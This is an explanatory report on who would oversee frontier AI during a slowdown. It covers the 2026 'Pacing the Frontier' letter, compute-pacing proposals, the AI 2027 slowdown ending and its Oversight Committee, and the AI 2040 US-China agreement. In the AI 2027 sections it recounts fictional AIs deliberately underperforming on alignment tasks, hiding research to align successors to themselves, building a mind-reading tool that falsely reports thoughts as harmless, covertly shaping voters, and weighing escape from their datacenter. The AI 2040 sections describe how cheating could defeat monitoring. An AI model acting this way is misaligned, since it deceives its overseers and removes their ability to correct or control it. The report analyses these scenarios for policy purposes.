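# Who Controls Oversight of Frontier AI When Development Is Slowed or Paused

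## What a slowdown is and what overseeing one involves

A slowdown of frontier AI is a deliberate delay in building the most capable AI models. Developers can agree on one among themselves, a government can impose one, or several governments can write one into a treaty. For years, calls for a slowdown came mostly from academics and critics of the industry. In 2026, they increasingly came from co-founders and chief scientists of the companies that build the models, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any slowdown needs an overseer to inspect those companies, decide whether their work is safe, and tell them when to stop and when they may resume. This gives the overseer a lot of power, and people who agree that AI should go slower disagree about who should have it.

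### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, whether or not the public can use it. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer (a company, or in principle a state project) starts with weights that are close to random. During training, computers run the model over enormous amounts of text and other data, compare its predictions with what came next, and adjust the weights to make its predictions slightly more accurate. In later stages, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or proving a theorem, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Training requires compute, in the form of many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months.

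Training produces a file of weights. Running that file to produce answers or actions is called inference, which also takes compute. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Chips are much easier to track because they are bulky, expensive and countable, which is why so many plans for slowing AI start with them.

Developers normally use a new model internally before they release it to the public, if they release it at all. They test it and use it to write code and run experiments. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another company. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. An inspector who looked only at models due for release would have missed it.

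The case for a slowdown also begins with internal use. In its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described handing a growing share of AI development to AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Code shipped is a crude measure of research progress. Anthropic itself wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human help, had not arrived and might never.

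The main worry about fully automating AI research is the loss of time. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that slow human work used to leave a gap between one model and the next. Researchers used the gap to find out what they had built, and everyone else used it to patch their software. Hammond expects full automation to close the gap, so that a jump in capability that recently took three to six months would come at least once a day. He adds that no US law explicitly forbids a company from letting this process run.

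The daily jump is an extreme forecast, but a weaker version of the worry is harder to dismiss. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that AI-assisted research could move faster than institutions even without an intelligence explosion, because lawmaking gets difficult once passing a bill takes longer than developing the next generation of models.

### Slowdown, pause and halt

People in this debate have several words for going slower, and they often hear one when somebody has used another.

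A slowdown, or pacing, lets development continue but delays the arrival of AI above a given level of capability. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenarios *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, uses roughly this definition. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a single country or to the whole world. A pause is a temporary stop to training or improving frontier models, by one developer or by all of them. A halt is a stop with no end date that lasts until the parties agree that certain conditions hold.

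These positions are far apart. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wants the option of a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Anthropic's chief executive took a similar position in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow their capability gains and that progress will still seem fast. By the end of November, Amodei was calling a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. After the September essay, Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026)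 changed the 50 to 85 in response to Amodei's November promise that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The choice also changes the overseers' job. To enforce a pause, they mostly need to detect whether anyone is still training, and somebody has to decide when the pause ends. Under a halt, whoever certifies that the conditions hold decides whether frontier development ever resumes. A slowdown is in some ways the most demanding of the three, because somebody has to keep measuring progress and adjusting its speed, and there is no agreed way to measure it. Leicht sorts the proposed methods for slowing development into limits on inputs such as compute, safety tests that a developer must pass before going further, and direct limits on how much progress may happen at a time. In Leicht's judgment, nobody knew as of November 2026 what pacing would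 mean in practice.

### Five questions about oversight

Oversight here means the powers to see a developer's work, judge it, set its limits, and stop or restart it. It is easy to talk as if these came as a package, with "the government" or "the labs" holding all of them. They can come apart, so it helps to ask about each one, and then about the people who hold it:

- Who can see the work, including models that never reach the public?
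- Who judges whether it is safe?
- Who sets the limit on how far or how fast a developer may go?
- Who can stop the work, and who can let it start again?
- Who appoints the overseers, and who can remove them?

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), for example, proposes that each company regularly disclose how it divides its compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In the paper's sample disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to research on new capabilities, 19 percent to serving customers, and 4 percent to other research such as safety. To slow that company down, someone would change the split. In the slower version, capabilities research gets 19 percent and serving customers gets 51 percent.

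Suppose Congress wrote a cap on compute into law. Legislators would set the limit, and an auditor would see the company's records. The company's own engineers would move the chips from one job to another, and could move them back if nobody was looking. No one would have judged whether any particular model was safe, since a cap on compute doesn't require it. It would matter a good deal who picks the auditor, because an auditor the company hires and can fire has a motive to be lenient about doubtful figures, and one whom a politician can dismiss at will has a motive to report whatever that politician wants.

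### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), arguing that society may need the option to buy time. They write that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also argue that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind its competitors, and that the world has no tools for slowing everyone together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

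Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reports that *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,224 signatories within about a day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 on 2 August, and a later copy of the letter lists 1,386. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent. Early on, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic, 3.3 percent of OpenAI and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind had signed, which makes the signatories a small but senior minority of the workforce.

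OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic linked the letter to its June research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that the company had helped shape the letter's wording and had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported.

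The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but left the decision to use it for later. Many people missed this. A CNN report, which ABC7 in Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), said the signatories were urging the government to slow AI so that safety measures could catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders called their proposal "a pause button" and demanded that Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg press it immediately.

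Critics also responded quickly. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed their complaints: that the companies wanted regulatory capture (rules that suit established firms and shut out rivals), that they were naive about China, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer and signatory, responded to the first two in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), writing that the signatories O'Callahan knows are sincere and that China's rulers have as much to lose from uncontrollable AI as anyone. The leading Chinese companies also publish their model weights, so the world would notice if they stopped. But sincere people can still favor rules that suit their employer, and one of the employers contributed to the text. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at only six to nine months and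 warned that heavy regulation could lose it, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The remaining complaint, that the companies could just stop, challenges the letter's main premise. The usual defense is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would be safer if all slowed, but any company that slows alone loses ground to the rest. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes this description, arguing that if the danger is great enough, stopping alone is rational, and each developer that stops makes it easier for the next. In August, Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but was less confident than two weeks before.

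Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, objected from the other side. In a clause-by-clause response, Soares argued that the letter understates the danger nearly throughout. The letter opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better, though this "is not guaranteed". Soares responded that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or one above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it the same day. Soares also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories want time for, would contain a machine that was rapidly improving itself. Soares thought the sentence about these measures should have mentioned an option to *stop* before automated research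 runs out of control, but was still glad that the statement exists.

Soares has good evidence from inside the companies for his point about candor. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, which no reader would guess from "not guaranteed". Mowshowitz concedes most of this but defends the wording because many people would not have signed a statement that used the word "stop". He is probably right, but the resulting sentence is mild enough that its 1,224 signatories include people who want very different things.

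They also differ on control. The text gives the US government a supporting role but does not specify who would hold the tools, who would decide when to use them, or how those decision-makers could be removed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to set the pace, and says this is impossible until the public and policymakers can see what happens in training and internal use. Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation can make things worse. Hammond suggests that the quickest route is an industry consortium with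 an antitrust exemption, which would pay for an independent verification body and enforce coordinated delays. The companies would then control the slowdown collectively, which is roughly what critics who talk of regulatory capture fear.

The US government had already begun some oversight of frontier AI. The signatories propose to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", probably a reference to President Trump's executive order on the voluntary sharing of certain advanced models. Monitoring releases does little about automated research, which happens inside the companies before any release. The government had also begun to use blunter powers. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national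 security concerns. Leicht expects more such actions if nobody works out a better method in time, with politicians who are alarmed by the speed of AI shutting down a lab or two, or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now banned.

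## AI 2027's slowdown ending and its committee of executives and officials

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, fifteen months before the employees' letter. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research and ends up with an AI it cannot trust. The story describes in some detail how politicians might take charge of a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

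AI 2027 has two endings and recommends neither. The race ending, written first and presented as the most plausible, has OpenBrain race on and humanity die out. The slowdown ending starts from the same point in October 2027 and is an attempt to find the likeliest way for humans to stay in control. In both, an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials decides whether to slow down.

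### A leaked memo and an amended contract

In early 2027, very few people in the story know what OpenBrain's best model can do. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 people at the company and 50 officials, 15 of them from the White House. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. Congress and the courts are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President to step in. OpenBrain has promised to show Britain its models before deployment, but it defined deployment as release to outsiders, so Britain doesn't see the models the company keeps for itself.

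By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about 50 times human thinking speed and making a year of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-3, the older model that checks Agent-4's work, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if the intact copies had been spending effort on doing those tasks badly. Probes that look for particular kinds of thought inside a model also show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to. This evidence isn't proof, but the alignment researchers circulate a memo about it, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The executives are interested but hesitate because DeepCent, China's leading developer, is only two months behind.

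A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. This is a lucky break, since a demand for security clearances earlier that year had pushed out some of the employees most sympathetic to AI safety, for fear that they would leak. Members of Congress issue subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, expands the government's 2026 contract with the company. The new terms create the Oversight Committee, a joint management committee of company leaders and several government employees. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest.

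A contract is a weak basis for such a committee. Congress never votes on it, and the two sides that wrote the contract can presumably rewrite it whenever they agree. The executives sit on the committee because they run the company, and AI 2027 describes no way for outsiders to remove them.

### Six votes to four

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility if the company keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and better monitoring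 while work continues at almost full speed.

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, it hears the same arguments but votes 6–4 to continue, which means only two members vote differently.

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee members who lose the vote have no further recourse, and the committee never gets another good chance to change its mind. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which works out what evidence would make the committee slow down and ensures that none appears. Agent-5 also supplies a tool for reading a model's thoughts that gives the right answer in every test and afterward falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee could still order a stop, but it gives Agent-5 more autonomy because everything its members can see comes from the system they are supposed to be judging.

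### What the outside researchers can do

Agent-4 keeps running after the vote to slow down. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which half a million copies had been communicating, so the copies now have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message. The company then vets several dozen of the best outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. According to the AI Futures Project, this quintuples the project's expertise and reduces groupthink. OpenBrain had only about ten researchers on the inside with at least a year's experience working on aligning superhuman AI, so the new total is around fifty.

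The enlarged team takes frozen copies of Agent-4 from successive weeks, isolates them, and asks each one the same questions about its earlier research. All the copies say their techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. The researchers know the field well enough to be suspicious, and when they press for details, the copies cannot coordinate their answers and contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 had mostly solved the problem of reading an AI's internal workings and had hidden the solution so that it could align the next model to itself. OpenBrain's leaders finally shut Agent-4 down, though Kokotajlo and Lifland say far less evidence would have been enough for most people.

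After that, the team debates dozens of approaches and puts the most resources into models that reason in plain English, while avoiding training that would make the reasoning look nice. The first of these models, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but humans can read its reasoning and would notice if it were plotting. By January 2028, hundreds of alignment researchers have joined, and with Safer-1's help they have built Safer-2, which is readable and aligned.

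The outside researchers have a great deal of influence on the science. They help to get the evidence that leads to Agent-4's shutdown, and they bring in schools of thought that OpenBrain lacked. But they have no seat or vote on the committee. OpenBrain vets them by criteria that AI 2027 never gives, so nothing prevents the company from leaving out a researcher it considers hostile. OpenBrain's leaders also decide when the evidence is good enough to act on.

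This matters most in April 2028, when OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is far smarter than the best humans in every field. The safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe) seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it and most of the tests. People disagree about whether the AIs are aligned, and some beg for more time. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The researchers have no way to make it wait, short of resigning or leaking another memo.

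By then the slowdown is long over. Safer-2 had roughly caught up with the October version of Agent-4 by January. In February the President consulted the committee, turned down the option of a deal with China, and chose to race for victory. The vote to slow down delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the other ending to April 2028 in this one.

### Merging six companies into one

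OpenBrain also loses its lead over DeepCent because of the slowdown, and the response shifts power within America. In November 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which grants certain powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. American owners hold about 70 percent in all, but the other 20 percent sits in small clusters, runs critical services, or is too hard to gather and secure. China has 10 percent, so OpenBrain has five times as much.

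The plan works only because the rival chief executives cooperate. In July they had lobbied for regulations to slow OpenBrain down. Now they decline to sue and accept token payments for their chips, and in return they and many of their staff get places in the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that seizing the datacenters over the owners' objections would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". They suggest that the owners could instead be "brought in and thereby bought off".

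By pooling compute, the merger helps the country make up the ground it loses when it slows its best developer while a rival keeps going. But it also removes the five competitors that were best placed to object, because they knew enough about frontier AI to recognize a bad decision at OpenBrain and had a commercial reason to say so. After November, their leaders share in the decisions, and a researcher who resigns in protest no longer has a leading American competitor to join.

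### The committee's rules for itself

The members of the new leadership soon realize how much power they are about to have. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a document called the Spec, which lists goals and rules for their behavior. Its wording is vague, but it seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. A few people fantasize about taking over the world, perhaps by secretly training the AIs to serve them while the AIs still claim to obey everyone else. Nobody tries it, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. It also helps that the models now think in English, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

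The Oversight Committee then formalizes this standoff in a set of rules. Its members are now five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the President.

The full committee must sign off on any change to the Spec, which stops a chief executive from quietly rewriting the AIs' loyalties and a president from changing them by order. If sign-off must be unanimous, any one member can also block an improvement, such as a clause giving Congress some authority over the AIs.

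The committee also ranks its own formal orders above those of individual project leaders and adds to the Spec that AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. The second rule matters because AIs now do most of the work of building their successors, so anyone who wanted a secretly loyal model would need their help. However, the rule works only if training gets the AIs to follow it, and Agent-4 did not follow the Spec that OpenBrain trained it on.

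As a last safeguard, every member can read the logs of all interactions with the models, as can the members' staff and AI assistants. A member who asks a superintelligence how to get rid of a colleague therefore has to assume that the colleague will find out. The logs would not reveal plotting done without an AI. With hundreds of thousands of copies running, people probably could not read more than a small fraction of the logs, so they would depend on their AI assistants to pick out what matters. Consumer data is exempt, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is harmless because consumers do not yet have the most powerful models. That reasoning looks weaker by May 2028, when the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman.

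The protection of readable thoughts is also temporary. Safer-3, in use by February 2028, has a more advanced design, and humans can no longer read its thoughts directly. They rely on Safer-2 to do this, and earlier models are to oversee each later one.

All these rules protect the committee members from each other. If the whole committee agreed to make the AIs loyal to itself, the change to the Spec would be fully approved, so the AIs would have no unapproved change to resist. Only the members and their staff could read about it in the logs. A staff member might go to the press, but the rules do not give outsiders access to the logs. AI 2027 acknowledges this problem. In its March 2028 section, the members ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee becoming too power-hungry, but they mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing concerns.

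### The 2028 election

The committee's first real test comes from domestic politics. By March 2028 Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee members support different candidates. Nobody can get its advice in secret because the logs are open. After some argument, the members agree to give both major parties the same access. The AI Futures Project attributes this partly to idealism and partly to the implicit threat of whistleblowing.

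AI 2027's slowdown ending describes a committee that, in September, includes the President and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. Enough members still vote to keep the election fair, so if the AI writes speeches for one side, the other side can have speeches too. At town halls, people ask the Vice President, who is running to succeed the President, who controls the AIs. The Vice President alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. The opponent wants Congress to be in control, but the Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow, and the public is mostly satisfied with that answer. The Vice President wins easily in November.

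Calling the election fair is generous. In May, OpenBrain had released the smaller Safer-4 with instructions to improve public sentiment around AI, and according to a note in AI 2027, nobody told the public about those instructions. The Vice President was trailing badly in March, when most people wanted AI development to stop, but was five points ahead by September. AI 2027 attributes the recovery to greater openness, a slower arms buildup and a peace treaty with China, but Safer-4's secret instructions are unlikely to have hurt the administration.

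The American and Chinese AIs negotiate the treaty between themselves, and the published text is a decoy. The real terms give Safer-4 most of the resources in space and the misaligned Chinese model the rest. Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, but the Chinese government believes the decoy, and the voters celebrate it.

### What becomes of the committee

Life after 2028 is comfortable for most people. Robots and fusion power arrive, poverty disappears even in developing countries, and those who lose their jobs get a basic income. The latest AI gives everyone honest advice, "except on certain topics". Some people become trillionaires, but even they rank below the small group that controls the AIs. The government runs a surveillance system that it uses mostly against real crime, and the AI is good enough at public relations to soften much of the dissent. Around 2030 the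 AIs help bring about a bloodless coup in China, followed by elections. Countries then join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

AI 2027 leaves the committee's fate open. It suggests that the committee cannot hold all the hard power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone, because people will eventually understand how much power it has and ask for it back. The committee will then have to give way or subvert democracy, and AI 2027 presents both outcomes as plausible.

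The hopeful version depends on the committee being divided. Some members may want power to be widely shared, and they can warn Congress or the press if others start plotting to take control. Congress could do little against a united committee backed by every AI in the government and the army. If the members are divided, though, the AIs will not all be working for one side, and Congress has some ability to act. Control could then pass to Congress and perhaps later to the public.

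Some committee members, however, are ambitious and have no moral qualms. Others may have done things on their way up that the public would discover if it had a superintelligent investigator. The committee can also ask its AI for the safest way to take over, which might be to keep elections and manipulate the voters. AI 2027 predicts that the real struggle will have taken place in 2028, and that by 2030 every member will know the outcome, even if nobody else does. Voters may have had their last say over AI in an election where they were not told who controlled the AI.

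### How much of this is luck

Max Harms, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), admires the scenario but considers only the race ending realistic. Harms finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. One is that Agent-4 waits in its datacenter for the committee to act. Harms argues that an AI that capable would have read *AI 2027* and would escape as a precaution. Harms also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously, and thinks the calm before the election is wishful because a fight over the presidency would probably break up the cooperation.

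Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that an AI would do better to stay than to escape, because an escape would probably be noticed, while an AI that still looks trustworthy gets to design its successor. They acknowledge that they could be wrong. They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no memo to leak.

Other critics have focused on how easily alignment is solved. One says in a 2025 video by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that people slow down a little, use AI to solve alignment, and "that just works", which looks like "a fantasy story". AI 2027 attributes the speed to AIs doing nearly all the labor. It estimates that hundreds of top researchers would need many years on their own, but with Safer-1 they can try many training methods and read its thoughts to see which ones worked.

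That is a real mechanism, but the critics appear to be right about its speed, and Kokotajlo no longer seems to expect it to work so fast, if he ever did. In the ending, researchers produce an aligned Safer-2 about three months after the vote. In a July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo says that alignment will obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. A smart misaligned AI can hide its goals until it is too late to correct them, so researchers may not get the quick feedback they need to fix problems as they go.

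AI 2027 presents the slowdown ending as a best guess at how people might muddle through, with help from luck and from "virtuous people winning power struggles". Critics pay less attention to the second condition than to the first, but virtuous winners would be just as necessary if alignment succeeded, because better-aligned AIs would more reliably carry out whatever the committee orders.

Just before its two endings, *AI 2027* warns that the slowdown is not a recommendation. It endorses the decision to slow down, but not many of the choices that follow, and promises quite different policy proposals. Those came in 2026 with *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare as "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". He and his co-authors have since rejected the merger, among other choices. Kokotajlo now says it would be terrible for a monopoly or an oligopoly to control AI, and according to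 Axios' *First look* (2026), the new plan would spread power across more companies and countries.

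## AI 2040's agreement between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a deal between the American and Chinese governments to slow AI down. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without intervention, and the deal delays it to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, has 2030 as his median date for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expects it sooner.

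In the story, AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose a policy in 2029. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists America's options: race to superintelligence, use its lead to do safety work (roughly AI 2027's slowdown ending), sabotage Chinese projects to buy time, shut AI development down, or make a deal. China has a reason to accept a deal because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

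Kokotajlo and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse.

### Finding the chips

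The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to work even if each side cheats whenever it can. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The governments start by controlling the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. All of these companies are in the United States, in China, or in places that depend heavily on one of the two. The governments order the companies to supply only licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors to check that they comply.

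Next, the governments look for existing chips. Most are in datacenters the size of small cities, which are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 percent of the chips.

Customer records are least reliable for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, measured by compute, into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

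The 98.5 percent could still be right, because it appears to be a share of the world's chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be 3 million, well above Epoch AI's highest figure for 2025. But in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites figures from the plan that give China 8 percent of the world's compute before the deal. If all the missing chips were Chinese, China would be hiding nearly a fifth of what it owns. Alexander's claim that America could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 percent of China's chips therefore looks too optimistic.

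A hidden project would still be small compared with the open ones. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered a case in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret datacenter under a hydroelectric power station. They estimated its power supply, smuggled chips and rate of progress, and concluded that it would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if such a project could get there in only two years, the big companies could do it in a few months with their far larger datacenters, and the current race is even more dangerous than it looks. That is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, although the deal would not be safe either if two years were enough.

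### Inspected datacenters and a shared ceiling

The whole world stops training new models while the governments count chips and negotiate, according to a blogger's *Executive summary* of the plan. Inspectors would probably verify the halt by checking that datacenters run only inference.

The countries then move their chips to licensed datacenters called whitesites, where the other side can install monitoring devices and send people to check them for tampering. Alexander thinks the devices would take one or two years to develop. The AI Futures Project estimates that the first set would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new datacenter. Inspectors at the chip factories make sure that new chips go to whitesites too.

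Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on how capable the models may be. The two countries raise this limit together, at the same rate. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell the models, and people everywhere can use them. The governments try to get most of the improvement from more compute and hold back new algorithms, because an algorithm is information and could leak to a hidden project.

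Alexander gives several reasons not to slow development further. Arms agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden projects also make more progress the more time they have. And as chips and algorithms improve, a model that now takes a city-sized datacenter to train may one day need only a university's computers, and no inspector could find all of those. Alexander therefore thinks governments would have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal.

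In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AIs about as capable as the top human experts, because they think people could still control such AIs even without being sure of the AIs' goals. The AIs work inside secured datacenters with so little bandwidth to the outside that copying out their weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything these AIs do and report anything suspicious to people. Billions of copies of the AIs work on alignment during the pause.

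In AI 2040, the pause can go on indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. If researchers solve it, perhaps around 2040, humans hand part of the control over the slowdown to aligned AIs. The AIs get the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to decide ordinary policy.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The ceiling limits what the AIs can do, but the number of chips keeps growing, so the deal's collapse would be more dangerous every year. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033 it might be only a month away because it would have so much more compute, and a single company could reach superintelligence without anyone else knowing.

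Plan A's remedy is to let each side destroy the datacenters the other has built since the deal. Mowshowitz calls this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier proposal in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter attempts at AI dominance.

Kokotajlo recommends combining two methods. First, manufacturers would design new chips to stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Second, in case somebody finds a way around the codes, the United States would build its new datacenters in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal failed, each country could send troops to seize the other's nearby datacenters, and the owners would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived. That would be an expensive disaster, but Kokotajlo thinks it would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese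 missiles landing in northern Virginia. Each country would also keep as many chips as it had before the deal in a reserve that its rival could not destroy.

Kokotajlo wants any government that destroys its rival's compute to expect to lose its own. A government would then do this only to stop something it feared more than that loss, rather than over a tariff. One example is an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs at an accelerating rate.

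The host countries would have to agree. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, doesn't think Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese datacenters, especially if Canada were chosen because it is a soft target. Kokotajlo replies that another country could host them, and that many would want to because hosting brings power. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask for visibility into the datacenters or part ownership of them. It could also destroy them, since they would be on its territory. Kokotajlo doesn't want North Korea to have that ability, expects a lot of squabbling over who gets it, and thinks it very plausible that the squabbling would prevent any good deal.

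### Davidson's dry tinder

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry tinder. By his reading of the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion would be about 25 times faster by 2033 and 625 times faster by 2040. One that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

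Banned algorithms would also accumulate. The plan requires companies to publish new algorithms even when governments ban their use, so anyone who broke the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once.

At these speeds, the threat of destruction works only if the other side detects cheating and acts within hours. Davidson doubts that it could, because the cheating side would have millions of expert-level AIs to search for holes in the monitoring and could copy its models' weights elsewhere before losing its datacenters. Placing the datacenters also gets harder once a third power catches up. If Europe builds some within reach of America and others within reach of China, America can no longer stop a European project without Chinese help.

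Davidson worries most about whether a government would destroy a cheating country's datacenters. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American datacenters, China would lose its own in retaliation. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep theirs. Fear of retaliation discourages a first nuclear strike, but under this agreement the first strike is the punishment for cheating, so the same fear discourages the punishment.

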